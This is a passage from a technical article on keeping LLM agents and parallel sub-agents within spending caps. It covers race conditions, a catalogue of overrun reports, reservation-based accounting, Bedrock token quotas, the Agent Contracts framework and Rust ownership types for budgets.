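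If the children had run one after another, the same code would have kept spending within the cap. The first child would have brought the total to 23. The second would have passed the check, since 23 + 31 is 54, and brought the total to 46. The third would have failed, since 46 + 31 is 77. Running the children in parallel raised spending from 46 units to 69.

The Python program ran all three children by switching between them. While one child waited for the model's answer, the program moved to the next and ran that child's check. The race therefore requires only that the program start another check while a call is still waiting, which can happen on a single processor.

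Version B used a lock, which lets only one child at a time work with the total. A child took the lock, checked the budget, set aside 31 units and released the lock before calling the model. Another 31 units for the second child would have brought the total to 62, over the cap of 60, so the program refused it and the third. The first call used only 23 units and returned the other 8. The lock kept the total under the cap, but it also blocked a second call that would have fit based on the units the calls actually used.

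In version C, the program divided the 60 units into three shares of 20 before the children started. Each share was smaller than the estimate of 31, so no child ran. Version D used the same program with a cap of 100. Each child had 33 units, all three ran, and they spent 69 units in total.

Version E repeated the locked approach in Rust to test whether the result depended on the language. As in version B, only one child ran. But Khan gave this version a much shorter prompt, so each call used 1 unit instead of 23.

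Only version B can be compared directly with version A, because it had the same cap and cost per call, and at least one call ran. Version C made no calls. In version D the cap was high enough for all three calls, so the unlocked program would not have overshot either. Khan tested the unlocked program with caps of 50, 60, 69 and 100, and it overshot only when three calls cost more than the cap. In version E, three unlocked calls would have spent only 3 of the 60 units, so the absence of overshoot is not evidence that the lock worked. Version E does show that the lock admitted one child and refused two, as it had in Python.

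Khan argues for Rust because its compiler catches developers' mistakes. It rejects a program that hands the same budget to two children, copies the budget or uses it again after dividing it. Khan wrote three Rust versions of the faulty program, and none of them compiled. A Python developer can get the same protection from a lock, but has to remember to write it.

The experiment shows how the race works but doesn't measure how often it happens. Khan wrote the unlocked program to contain the fault and chose a cap that three calls would exceed. Given those choices and nearly identical repeats, 30 overshoots in 30 trials is the expected result. The models are no longer the newest, but a better model wouldn't remove the fault, which is in the program that does the counting.

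### How many reported overruns involve delegation

The preprint's largest contribution is a catalogue of budget problems in agent software. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 GitHub projects and kept 110 reports from 2023 to April 2026. Of these, 63 are confirmed overruns that users experienced. In another 28, the developers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken. The rest are 14 feature requests and 5 borderline cases.

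The most expensive incident cost one user about $2,150. In another, a Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because of a loop in the step that shortens long conversations. Khan found no case where someone caught an overrun before any user paid for it. This is partly because of the method, since an overrun that nobody paid for is unlikely to produce a bug report.

Khan sorted the 110 reports into eight groups by cause:

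| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs missing from reports or hard to track | 22 |
| Prompts that grow as the agent works | 13 |
| Storage | 13 |
| No working budget control | 12 |
| Delegation fan-out | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

The group of reports that Khan links to the race is delegation fan-out, in which one agent hands work to several others. It accounts for 11 of the 110 reports in the full catalogue, while retry loops, which can make a single sequential agent exceed its budget, account for 27. Only 63 of the 110 reports are confirmed overruns, so fan-out may have caused fewer than 11 of those.

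The grouping is also uncertain. A second person sorted the same reports independently, and Khan measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the eight causes, kappa was 0.44, which is usually considered moderate. Khan calls the groups exploratory and notes that a retry loop can be hard to distinguish from delegation fan-out. The raters agreed much better on whether a report was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a developer's comment or a feature request, with a kappa of 0.837. However, Khan contradicts this account elsewhere in the preprint by writing that nobody repeated the sorting.

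These counts can't show what share of agents overspend. Khan chose projects with at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) that either offered a budget setting or already had a report of runaway cost, and then searched them for words such as "budget" and "infinite loop". The sample leaves out closed products such as Cursor. As a check, Khan examined 20 other popular projects without choosing them for failures and found similar reports in 12. But only one person classified those reports, and the evidence for many was only a title and a first comment.

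The catalogue may also understate how much parallel work matters now. Of the 110 reports, 95 date from 2025 or earlier, before Moonshot AI released its swarm of up to 100 sub-agents in January 2026. When few agents run at once, the race causes a small overshoot that a user might never notice or report.

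## Reserving the cost before the call starts

A harness can stop parallel calls from exceeding a shared cap by reserving the most each call could cost before sending it. Later checks against the cap count this reservation until the call ends, when the harness replaces it with the actual cost.

### Four steps for each call

1. Estimate the most the call could cost.
2. Add that amount to all recorded costs and open reservations. If the sum fits under the cap, record the new reservation. Otherwise refuse the call.
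3. Run the call.
4. Remove the reservation and record the actual cost.

Cycles, a budget-control service for agents, illustrates this with a task that reserves 100 units and uses 63. Settlement records the 63 and returns the other 37 to the budget. If a call never runs, the harness has to release its whole reservation. Otherwise, reservations for calls that never ran build up, and the harness refuses new calls even though there is still money to pay for them.

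The check and the reservation have to be atomic, meaning that no other operation can come between them. Otherwise the original race returns. A lock like the one in Khan's experiment is enough. It adds little delay, because agents wait a fraction of a millisecond for each other's bookkeeping rather than several seconds for each other's searches.

Suppose three sub-agents share a $10 cap and have spent $9.00. Each requests a search whose price depends on the number of results, up to $0.40.

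| Time | Event | Recorded total | Open reservations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | The harness reserves $0.40 and sends A's search | $9.00 | $0.40 | $9.40 |
| 0.01 s | The harness reserves $0.40 and sends B's search | $9.00 | $0.80 | $9.80 |
| 0.02 s | The harness refuses C's search, which would bring the sum to $10.20 | $9.00 | $0.80 | $9.80 |
| 4.00 s | A's search finishes and costs $0.15 | $9.15 | $0.40 | $9.55 |
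| 4.01 s | C tries again, and the harness reserves $0.40 and sends the search | $9.15 | $0.80 | $9.95 |
| 5.00 s | B's search finishes and costs $0.30 | $9.45 | $0.40 | $9.85 |
| 9.00 s | C's search finishes and costs $0.25 | $9.70 | $0 | $9.70 |

Running all three searches at once would also have brought the total to $9.70, so the refusal delayed C by four seconds and saved no money. But the actual cost couldn't be known in advance, and at the maximum price the three searches would have brought the total to $10.20.

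A harness can check whether waiting might help by adding the new reservation to the recorded total, without the open reservations, and comparing the sum with the cap. When it refused C, $9.00 + $0.40 fit under the cap, and only the open reservations pushed the total over. A harness that treats every refusal as final would have ended C's work with $0.55 unspent. If the recorded total had been $9.70, waiting would not have helped. Cycles also suggests switching to a smaller model, disabling expensive tools or asking a person for approval.

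### Why the total cannot pass the cap

Let L be the cap and R the recorded total, as before, and let H be the sum of all open reservations. The harness has to keep

R + H ≤ L

at all times. At the start, both R and H are zero, so this holds. The harness adds a reservation r only if R + H + r ≤ L, so it still holds afterward. When the call ends at an actual cost of c, the harness subtracts r from H and adds c to R. If c is no larger than r, the sum R + H stays the same or falls. Releasing the reservation of a call that never ran also lowers the sum. So none of these steps can bring R + H above L.

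The real total at any moment is R plus whatever the calls in progress have cost so far. No call has cost more than its reservation, so together they have cost at most H. This gives

real total ≤ R + H ≤ L.

This result does not depend on the number of calls in progress. With reservations, 300 sub-agents are as safe as one, provided that no call costs more than its reservation. If the harness instead counts calls afterwards, each additional call in progress can add to the overshoot.

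Settlement also has to be atomic. If the harness removes a $0.40 reservation and records the actual $0.30 a moment later, another agent can check the budget in between and see $0.30 more than is actually available. Recording the cost first is safe, but the harness briefly counts the call twice and may refuse another call unnecessarily. The Go package documented on pkg.go.dev has an optional reservation mode that makes both changes in one write.

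However, its check for new calls is looser than the one in the proof. As documented, it admits a call whenever spending plus existing reservations is below the limit, without first adding the new reservation. With $9.90 already committed under a $10 limit, it would admit a $0.30 call, and the total could reach $10.20. The total could therefore exceed the limit by almost one reservation, although the documentation states that no excess is possible if each estimate is an upper bound. The excess would not grow with the number of parallel calls.

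### Warehouse stock and prepaid phone calls

Reservations are much older than language-model agents. O'Neil's *Escrow Transactional Method* (1986) deals with database totals that many transactions update at once, such as the quantity of a product on hand. If each transaction locks the total until it finishes, the others have to wait. Under the escrow method, a transaction sets aside only the quantity it may need, and others can use the rest.

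Suppose a warehouse has 100 lamps and a customer is in the middle of ordering 50. The order may still fall through, so the stock will end up at either 100 or 50. The database checks the next order against the lower figure. It refuses an order for 60, which could leave the stock at minus 10, but accepts an order for 30, which would leave at least 20. For an agent's budget, the equivalent figure is L − R − H, the money that will remain if every call in progress costs its full reservation.

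Prepaid phone service adds a difficulty, because nobody knows at the start how long a call will last. RFC 8506, a 2019 technical standard for charging prepaid customers, handles this with a series of small reservations. The network requests credit from a charging server, which reserves part of the customer's balance and grants a limited amount of service, such as five minutes. When the network requests more, it reports how much the customer has used. If the balance runs out, the network can end the call.

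A harness could use the same method for a rented server. At an assumed price of $0.60 per hour, it could reserve $0.10 for each ten minutes and shut the server down when the next reservation doesn't fit in the remaining budget. This works only for calls that the harness can interrupt. It can't split a hotel booking this way, so it must reserve the full price before it sends the request.

### Unknown cost and known maximum

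An estimate is an upper bound only if something prevents the call from costing more, such as a fixed price or a time limit. For a call to a language model, the developer can send an output limit, often named `max_tokens`, which tells the provider to stop the answer at a given length. The reservation is then

r = (input price × estimated input tokens) + (output price × output limit).

At assumed prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a request with 2,000 input tokens and an output limit of 1,000 needs a reservation of $0.006 + $0.015 = $0.021. If the answer is 100 tokens, the call costs $0.0075 and settlement returns the remaining $0.0135.

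Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, are more pessimistic about what a harness can enforce. They propose a formal contract that limits each agent's tokens, calls, time and money. They argue that a call's token use is unknown until the call ends, since even services that send an answer piece by piece report the total only at the end. They conclude that a contract can't stop a single large call from exceeding the budget and can only prevent later calls. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it.

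But a harness can enforce a budget before the actual cost is known, as long as the maximum is known. In the example above, it can safely send the request whether the answer will have 100 tokens or 1,000, because it has reserved enough for 1,000. Ye and Tan partly accept this, since they also describe output limits as a way to enforce cost ceilings approximately. Their objection still applies to calls without an output limit, and to any harness that waits for the actual cost before checking the budget.

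Khan reports that Ye and Tan's software can refuse calls before they start. In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and a cap of $0.02, it admitted one call and refused the next, as did Khan's own library and a Python counter with a lock. An earlier test is harder to interpret. The software's wrapper for model calls failed in every trial, so Khan enforced the cap in separate code. All 30 trials ended with a refusal, which Khan considers correct because the estimated cost of $0.003271 was 6.06 times the cap. But the stated cap was $0.0054, so the estimate was about 61% of the cap and the call should have been allowed.

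The harness can also lower the output limit to fit the remaining money. If $0.012 is left and the input costs $0.006, the other $0.006 pays for 400 output tokens at the assumed price, so the call can run with a limit of 400. But if the response needs more tokens than that, the provider cuts it off and still charges for it, and an incomplete tool call is usually unusable.

### How a call can cost more than its reservation

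Khan proves that the Token Budgets library stays within its cap if the estimate covers the input, the provider respects the output limit, the reported usage is not too low, and prices do not rise during the run. The proof is simple bookkeeping, so the guarantee is only as reliable as these assumptions.

Input is the easier part to estimate, because the harness has the full request before sending it. Khan's library starts from the request's length in bytes, which tends to be well above the token count because a token usually covers several bytes. But the provider may add and bill for its own text, for example when it expands tool descriptions. With Anthropic's models, the worst shortfall Khan found was a factor of 1.88, for nested tool descriptions, so the library doubles its estimate. In later tests against Anthropic's token counter, the doubled estimate was never too low, though it was sometimes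 almost ten times too high. Khan acknowledges that an unusual prompt or a change in how a provider splits text into tokens could still make the estimate too low.

Reasoning models can break the assumption about output. These models produce reasoning text before answering, which the provider may hide from the user but still bills for. According to Khan, the output limit does not cover these tokens for OpenAI's o-series, DeepSeek-R1 or Claude models with extended thinking, and a model can produce 5 to 50 times as many of them as visible tokens. In the example above, the harness reserved $0.015 for 1,000 output tokens. If the model produced another 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning outside the limit, the output could cost $0.09.

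Whether this can happen depends on what the provider's limit counts, which a developer has to check for each model. If the limit covers both the reasoning and the answer, the original reservation is large enough, but the model may reach the limit before it finishes the answer. If the limit covers only the answer, the developer needs a second limit on reasoning and a reservation that includes both.

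Khan's library can add a fixed amount for reasoning to each reservation. For a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million, the preprint gives this amount as 15,360 micro-cents. By Khan's own definition of the unit, the correct figure is 1,536. Reserving ten times too much is wasteful but safe, whereas reserving a tenth of the correct amount would have left most of the reasoning cost uncovered.

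The assumption about reported usage matters at settlement, when the harness returns the unused part of a reservation. If the provider reports less usage than it bills for, the harness returns too much. Khan cites four Pydantic AI bug reports about missing or wrong usage figures. To measure the effect, Khan simulated 1,000 runs at each of several levels of underreporting, with a $0.02 cap and with reservations and costs taken from real calls.

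| Usage reported by the provider | Runs over the cap | Average excess over the cap |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 of 1,000 | 0% |
| Half | 666 of 1,000 | 13.9% |
| One fifth | 1,000 of 1,000 | 137.9% |
| One tenth | 1,000 of 1,000 | 354.4% |

If a provider reports half of the true cost, real spending can approach twice the cap before the recorded total reaches the cap. Spending in the simulated runs stayed well below that level because the full reservation for each new call still had to fit under the cap, which stopped the agents early.

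A harness cannot detect underreported usage from its own records, since they contain only the reported figures. Comparing those records with the provider's bill helps. When Khan's simulation did this after every three calls, with one fifth of usage reported, the share of runs over the cap fell from 100% to 59% and the average excess from 138% to 23%. In practice, billing data may arrive too late for such frequent corrections. The harness can avoid relying on usage reports by never returning the unused part of a reservation. The guarantee then holds whatever the provider reports, but the agent has much less money to spend.

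A price increase during a run has a similar effect. If a provider doubles its prices and the harness keeps using the old price list, the harness reserves too little for each call and then records only half of what the call cost. Ignoring a discount is harmless because the harness only reserves too much. Khan notes, for example, that input stored from an earlier request can cost a tenth of the normal price.

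### The price of caution

Suppose an agent has $1 left and each call costs $0.02. If the harness reserves exactly that amount per call, the agent can run 50 calls at once. If it reserves five times as much, $0.10 per call, the agent can run only 10. In general, if the remaining budget is B, each call costs c and the harness reserves m times that cost, the maximum number of simultaneous calls is B ÷ (m × c), rounded down.

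The agent can still make most of the 50 calls, because settlement returns the unused part of each reservation. The first 10 calls cost $0.20, and the remaining $0.80 is enough to reserve eight more. The next round has six calls, the one after that has five, and so on. If every call takes four seconds, the agent makes 46 calls in 13 rounds, which takes 52 seconds instead of 4. It then has $0.08 left, which would pay for four more calls at their real price but is too little to reserve one.

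Large reservations therefore mainly slow the agent down when the budget is large, but they take up most of a small budget. Starting with only $0.08, the agent could not make any calls. Similarly, Khan's library refused the first call to Claude Haiku 4.5 under a cap of about half a cent.

Khan also tried the library in Rig, a Rust framework for agents, with a $0.05 cap and a list of 40 tasks. In one run, the agent completed 22 tasks for a total of $0.0404, and the library refused the other 18. The reservations averaged 5.64 times the actual cost, or about one cent per task. The remaining $0.0096 was slightly less than the average reservation, although it would have covered about five more tasks at their average actual cost.

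In a second run, four sub-agents worked in parallel and drew on the same $0.05. They spent $0.0400, so the shared reservations kept the total under the cap with several live calls in progress. The sub-agents reserved money in the order they asked for it, and one made 11 calls while another made two. This was a single deployment with one model and one kind of task, so it shows that the method can work but not how much money it would leave unused elsewhere.

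### Tighter estimates

A more accurate estimate allows more calls at once. Khan compares a static estimator, which applies a fixed formula to the number of bytes, with an adaptive version and with estimates based on a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The last column of the table applies each ratio to the agent with $1 left whose calls cost $0.02 each.

| Estimator | Reservation divided by actual cost | Added delay per call | Calls at once |
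|---|---|---|---|
| Static, mean | 6.20 | negligible | 8 |
| Static, median | 2.51 | negligible | 19 |
| Adaptive, median | 2.11 | negligible | 23 |
| Tokenizer-based | about 1.0 to 1.1 | 939 to 1,749 ms | 45 to 50 |

The static figures come from 5,190 calls. The mean is much higher than the median because some calls had extremely large reservations. For a service with 1,000 sessions a day averaging $0.50 each, Khan calculates that the static estimator would reserve about $3,000 a day to cover $500 of spending. If the operator pays the provider afterward, these reservations are only entries in the harness's records, but Khan considers them a real cost for operators who pay in advance, since they cannot use the reserved money elsewhere.

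Elsewhere in the preprint, Khan reports a larger advantage for the adaptive estimator than the slight one in the two medians. On a set of 100 prompts, actual costs were 47.5% of the adaptive reservations but only 25.5% of the static ones, so the static estimator reserved almost twice as much. The adaptive estimator never reserved too little on those prompts, but if they were a random sample, no failures in 100 would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, an agent that makes thousands of calls could exceed some of its reservations.

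Tokenizer-based estimates come closest to the actual cost, but the harness may have to ask the provider to count the tokens first. Amazon Bedrock, a platform for running models from several developers, offers token counting for Anthropic's models. AWS's *Count Tokens API supported for Anthropic’s Claude models now in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) describes it as a way to project costs before the model processes a prompt. Requesting a count before each call would add about 19 to 35 seconds to an agent's run of 20 sequential model calls, based on the delays Khan measured.

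Even with an exact count of the input, the harness can't know how long the answer will be. A reservation that covers the full output limit can be close to the actual cost only if the input accounts for most of the price or the answers nearly reach the limit. In the earlier example, the harness knew the input exactly and still reserved 2.8 times the cost of the call, because the answer used only 100 of the 1,000 output tokens allowed. For such calls, lowering the output limit reduces the excess reservation more than counting the input precisely does.

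### How Amazon Bedrock reserves output

Some providers reserve tokens in a similar way to enforce their own quotas. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* describes quotas for tokens per minute and per day. When a request arrives, Bedrock deducts the input tokens plus the full output limit, and rejects the request if that would exceed a quota. It adjusts the deduction while the model runs.

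This can block requests even when the models produce little text. If a developer sets no output limit, Bedrock uses the model's maximum. AWS re:Post's *tpm rpm quota monitoring dashboard for amazon bedrock* gives the example of a Claude Sonnet request with 1,000 input tokens and a default output limit of 64,000. Bedrock reserves 65,000 tokens, but the answer has only 100, so 63,900 go unused.

If the quota were one million tokens per minute, 15 such requests would reserve 975,000 tokens, and Bedrock would reject a sixteenth sent at the same moment. The 15 requests would process only 16,500 tokens in total. If the developer set the output limit to 500, each request would reserve 1,500 tokens, and 666 could start at the same time.

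Bedrock's opening deduction can be smaller than the quota a request ends up using. For some models, each output token uses more than one token of quota, a ratio AWS calls the burndown rate. The opening deduction, as AWS describes it, counts each token of the output limit only once. At an assumed burndown rate of five, a request with an output limit of 1,000 tokens would reserve 1,000 tokens of quota for its answer but could use 5,000. This does little harm to a quota that refills every minute, but a spending cap built the same way could let spending exceed the limit.

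Bedrock also has a newer interface with separate quotas for input and output. According to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, Bedrock checks the input plus the output limit against the input quota, then returns the unused part to that quota after the response. Bedrock counts output tokens against the output quota as the model produces them, and if that quota runs out, it stops the model and returns the unfinished answer. Microsoft says that Databricks, a data platform, also uses the developer's `max_tokens` setting to reserve output tokens.

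Ye and Tan list guaranteed token reservations and the ability to interrupt an answer among the features that model providers still lack. Amazon's quotas show that a provider can do both on its own servers. But these quotas limit an account's tokens per period, not how much one agent's task may use, so a harness still has to keep its own reservations for each task.

### Reservations that survive a crash

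If a harness keeps its reservations only in memory, it loses them when it crashes, while the calls it has already sent continue. For example, if it crashes with three searches in progress, each with a reservation of $0.40, the last recorded total leaves out up to $1.20 of spending. When the harness restarts and reads that total, it may admit new calls that would take spending over the limit.

*Agent libOS* writes the reservation to permanent storage before it contacts any outside service. Its preliminary check reserves nothing and only avoids preparing calls that are too large for the remaining budget.

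The software prepares each call in a single database transaction. It checks the agent's permission again, reserves the cost and records what it is about to do. If any step fails, none of them takes effect and the call isn't sent. The reservation counts against the agent and every agent above it in the chain that started it, so a sub-agent can't exceed its parent's budget.

After a crash, the software releases a reservation only if it can confirm that the call never started. If the call may have started and its usage is unknown, *Agent libOS* charges the full reservation. This may overstate the cost, but it keeps R + H from falling below what the agents have spent. If the accounting itself fails after an outside service has acted, the reservation stays open until the software can resolve it.

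These records don't limit spending, however. The software reserves one call and the maximum number of tokens for each model call, but that call may include several attempts to reach the provider. *Agent libOS* cautions that its counters therefore don't match the number of requests sent or the provider's bill. If a provider charges for failed attempts and the harness allows three attempts, it has to reserve enough money for all three to enforce a spending limit.

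## Dividing one budget among sub-agents

When sub-agents share one budget, the harness has to check the same total before every call and keep it correct while many calls are in progress. A parent agent can avoid this by dividing the money before the sub-agents start. If it has $9 and starts three sub-agents, it can give each $3, and the harness then checks each sub-agent's calls only against its own $3.

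### Why separate shares keep the total under the cap

Let B be the parent's budget, b₁ to bₙ the shares, and c₁ to cₙ the amounts the sub-agents spend. The parent chooses shares that add up to no more than B. If every sub-agent keeps within its share, then each cⱼ is at most bⱼ, and adding these up gives

c₁ + … + cₙ ≤ b₁ + … + bₙ ≤ B.

The sub-agents can make their calls in any order or all at once, because each sub-agent's check uses a total that no other sub-agent can change.

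The parent also has to subtract the shares from its own budget. If it gives away three shares of $3 but can still spend its original $9, the group can spend $18. The same rule applies at every level, so a sub-agent with $3 has to pay for any sub-agents of its own out of that $3.

Each sub-agent still needs a check that keeps it within its share. If it makes several calls at once, each can pass the check before the others are counted, so the harness has to reserve part of the share for each call. If it makes one call at a time, the harness only needs to check that the amount already used, plus a high enough estimate for the next call, fits within the share. If three such sub-agents drew on a shared total instead, the same check could let them exceed it by up to two calls.

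A weaker check that only compares past spending with a sub-agent's share lets each sub-agent exceed its share by almost the price of one call. For 300 sub-agents making $0.30 searches, the total excess could approach $90, the same as if they drew on one shared budget under this check.

### The conservation rule in Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan turned the division of budgets into a formal rule in Agent Contracts, the framework they published in January 2026. Besides its limits, each agent's contract specifies its inputs, outputs, tools and skills, success criteria and conditions for stopping. A main agent can issue contracts to its sub-agents, which can issue further contracts within their own limits. The conservation rule is

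Σⱼ cⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ ≤ B⁽ʳ⁾ for every resource r,

where cⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ is the amount of resource r that agent j consumes and B⁽ʳ⁾ is the budget for that resource. Because the rule covers each resource separately, a group with 100,000 tokens and 50 calls can't save tokens to pay for a 51st call. Ye and Tan intend the rule to hold whether the agents run in sequence or in parallel.

Before dividing a budget, the main agent holds back a reserve, typically 10–15%, for coordination and unexpected use. Ye and Tan offer three ways to allocate the rest. The table applies them to three agents sharing a budget of 100,000 tokens with a 10% reserve, using assumed weights and requests.

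| Method | How the agents get their shares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Every agent gets the same amount | 30,000 each |
| Proportional | Shares follow the estimated complexity of each sub-task, here 5 : 3 : 1 | 50,000, 30,000 and 10,000 |
| Negotiated | Agents request 60,000, 40,000 and 20,000, and a coordinator cuts each request by a quarter | 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000 |

Equal shares are suitable when nobody knows how hard the sub-tasks are. Proportional shares fit the work better, but only if someone can estimate the work in advance. When agents negotiate their shares, an agent may claim more than it needs, so Ye and Tan have the coordinator cap the requests.

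When an agent finishes, its unused tokens go back into a pool with the reserve:

available = reserve + Σ (bⱼ − cⱼ), summed over the finished agents.

If one of the agents with an equal share uses 18,000 of its 30,000 tokens, the other 12,000 return to the pool, which then holds 22,000. However, the formula doesn't subtract tokens the pool has already given to another agent. If another agent receives an extra 15,000, only 7,000 remain, but the formula still gives 22,000. A harness can avoid handing out the same tokens twice by subtracting from B the current shares of working agents and the tokens used by finished ones. In the example, this is 100,000 − 75,000 − 18,000 = 7,000.

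Returning unspent budget also helps parallel agents less than sequential ones. In a sequence, each agent's leftovers are available before the next agent starts. Parallel agents have no leftovers to share until one of them finishes, so an agent that runs short before then has to draw on the reserve, wait or stop.

### Fifty research topics

Ye and Tan tested delegation on 50 research topics from technology, science, business, health and society. Three agents worked on each topic: a researcher, an analyzer and a reporter. In one condition the agents had no limits. In the other, their contracts could allocate up to 100,000 tokens in total, the researcher could make at most six web searches, and the prompts stated the budget.

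Ye and Tan report no conservation violations in the 50 runs with contracts, even though these include the run in which an agent used 56,000 tokens against an allowance of 40,000 before the monitor halted it. This is possible because the software checked conservation when the main agent handed out the shares, by confirming that they added up to no more than the budget. An agent that later exceeds its share raises the group's consumption but doesn't change the sum of the shares.

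Suppose the other two agents had 60,000 tokens between them. The total then depends on how much of that they used:

| | Allocated | Used, if the others use half | Used, if the others use everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that passed its share | 40,000 | 56,000 | 56,000 |
| Other two agents | 60,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 86,000 | 116,000 |

Ye and Tan don't report the run's total consumption, so it is unclear whether the group stayed within 100,000 tokens. Their conservation rule limits consumption, but the test shows only that the software can add three allocations correctly. The halted agent is better evidence about enforcement. The monitor stopped it, but only after it had exceeded its limit by 16,000 tokens, more than a reserve of 10–15% would have covered.

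The test also provides little evidence about parallel agents. Ye and Tan write the pipeline as Researcher → Analyzer → Reporter, which indicates that each agent passed its results to the next. If an early agent in such a sequence uses too much, the main agent can still reduce the shares of later agents. Parallel agents would already be using their shares, and several could pass their limits before the monitor halted any of them. If three agents each exceeded their limits by 16,000 tokens, they would exceed the budget by 48,000.

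Contracts also made research quality more consistent, according to a panel of language models. The variance of the panel's scores was 26.7 times lower with contracts, but most of that difference came from one failed run without contracts. When Ye and Tan excluded that run, the variance was only 1.4 times lower.

Their other experiments tested limits without dividing a budget among parallel agents. The largest token saving came from 70 programming problems on which one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. Runs with no token limit and up to six rounds used an average of 34,606 tokens, while runs with a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds used 3,461. Token use without contracts varied so much that a few very long runs probably account for much of the saving. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant but could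 still be real. In a test with 24 crisis-communication tasks, a single agent used 23% fewer tokens under a contract. In another, with 50 logic puzzles, agents solved 70% in the most restricted mode and 86% in the least restricted.

### Shares that are too small to use

Dividing a budget can leave every sub-agent with too little for a single call. This happened in one version of Khan's forgetful-operator experiment, where each of three sub-agents had 20 of the 60 units but a call had to reserve 31.

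The undivided 60 units could cover one call, or two in a row. If the first call uses only 23 units, 37 remain after settlement, which is enough to reserve another 31 for the second.

The next table shows how many calls three sub-agents can have in progress at once when each call needs a reservation of 31 units and shares are whole numbers:

| Budget | Each share | Calls at once, separate shares | Calls at once, shared pool |
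|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 92 | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| 93 | 31 | 3 | 3 |
| 124 | 41 | 3 | 4 |

With a total budget of 92 units, none of the three sub-agents can do anything, but with 93 all three can work. The effect is largest when each share is about the size of a single reservation. With 3,000 units, each sub-agent would have 1,000, and losing the last 30 would hardly matter.

Money can also become stranded later in a run. Suppose the parent has 100 units, gives 33 to each of three sub-agents and keeps 1. Each sub-agent reserves 31 for a call that costs 23, which leaves 10 in its share. The three remainders and the parent's unit add up to 31, exactly enough to reserve another call, but no sub-agent can make that call unless the others return their money.

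If every call must reserve an amount r, a sub-agent can be left with almost r that it can't spend. Across n sub-agents, the unspendable amount can approach n × r, whereas a shared pool leaves less than r unspendable. With 300 sub-agents and $0.30 searches, almost $90 could go unused, about as much as the same group could overspend if the harness counted calls afterwards.

### Fixed shares, pooling and borrowing

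A shared pool with reservations avoids most of this waste. In Khan's trial with the Rig framework, four sub-agents sharing $0.05 made 23 calls. Equal fixed shares would have given each sub-agent $0.0125. Calls cost about $0.0017 each, so if each call required a reservation of about $0.01, as in the single-agent run, a sub-agent would have had too little left to reserve a third call. The group would have made only about 8 calls.

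A shared pool gives money to whichever sub-agent requests it first. A sub-agent stuck in a loop can spend the whole pool, and the sub-agent that writes up the results at the end of a pipeline may have nothing left. With fixed shares, the stuck sub-agent can waste only its own money, and the reporting sub-agent still has its share.

A harness can combine a pool with individual limits if it also charges each sub-agent's actions to every agent above it, as *Agent libOS* does. A parent with $10 could then give three sub-agents limits of $5 each. No sub-agent could spend more than half the money, and together they could not spend more than $10. But the limits add up to $15, so no sub-agent is guaranteed its full $5. The harness also has to check the parent's total before every call, as it would with a pool.

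Another option is to start with separate shares and let sub-agents borrow from each other. If A and B each have $5 and B needs $7, A can give up $2. The harness should lower A's limit to $3 before raising B's to $7, so that the limits never add up to more than $10. If it raises B's limit first, they briefly add up to $12, and both sub-agents could start calls that together exceed the budget.

| Arrangement | When a sub-agent needs outside approval | Money that may go unused | Most that one sub-agent can spend |
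|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | Never | Whatever is left in each share | Its own share |
| Shared pool | Before every call | Less than one reservation | The whole budget |
| Borrowing | When its share is too small | Leftovers that nobody lends | Its share plus what others give up |

Fixed shares work best when the sub-tasks are similar and each share covers many calls. When the budget covers only a few calls, or nobody can predict which sub-agent will need the money, a shared pool wastes less.

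### A budget that a program can't copy

The proof for separate shares fails if two sub-agents receive the same money. A developer might pass the parent's whole budget to each sub-agent by mistake, or let the parent keep spending money it has given away. The same problem arises if a developer saves an agent with $4 left and starts two copies of it, because each copy has a record of $4. *Agent libOS* prevents this by reserving the saved agent's budget from the current parent when it starts a copy.

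Khan's library uses Rust's ownership rules to prevent such mistakes in ordinary program code. A Rust value has one owner at a time, and passing it to another part of the program ends the first owner's access unless the value's type allows copying, which Khan's budget type doesn't. The type's `split` operation takes a whole budget and returns two smaller ones that add up to it. If a program splits 100 units into 60 and 40 and later code uses the original 100, the compiler rejects the program.

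The parent can then give the 40 units to a sub-agent and work with the other 60. If the sub-agent returns 15 units, `merge` combines them with what the parent has left, and neither old budget can be used again. The compiler checks all this before the program runs, so the parent and sub-agent can work at the same time without a lock.

Types with this property are called affine, meaning a program can use each value at most once. It can also discard the value, so a sub-agent that crashes with 15 units left may lose them. Khan accepts this loss because it can only reduce spending. A stricter type could force the program to account for every budget, but developers would then need extra code wherever an error ends a task early.

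The compiler doesn't check whether the amounts are right. In one of Khan's examples, a comment describes a share of $0.01, but the code splits off 10,000 units, which is $0.10 by the preprint's definition. The compiler accepts this because the two parts still add up to the original budget. Nor does it check whether a reservation covers the real cost of a call, so the cap still depends on estimates and on arithmetic done while the program runs.

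Code can also avoid the budget. A sub-agent with direct access to a model provider could make calls without using its share, and any code allowed to create budgets could create a new one. Khan's library restricts budget creation to an approved list of code. But a Rust project typically includes more than 100 outside libraries. Any of them could bypass Rust's safety rules and forge a budget, a risk Khan has not measured.

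The guarantee applies to source code. Khan has not proved that the compiled program preserves it, and estimates that a proof would take one person about 12 months. The guarantee also doesn't remove the need for locks when sub-agents share a pool. Khan's pool uses a lock internally, though a sub-agent still can't copy the reservation it takes from the pool.

### Leases for agents on several machines

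Rust's ownership rules apply within one running program, but sub-agents may run on several machines. If those machines shared one total, each call would need approval over the network, and a machine that could not reach the total could not start a call. With separate shares, each machine can check its own limit and contact the others only to move money.

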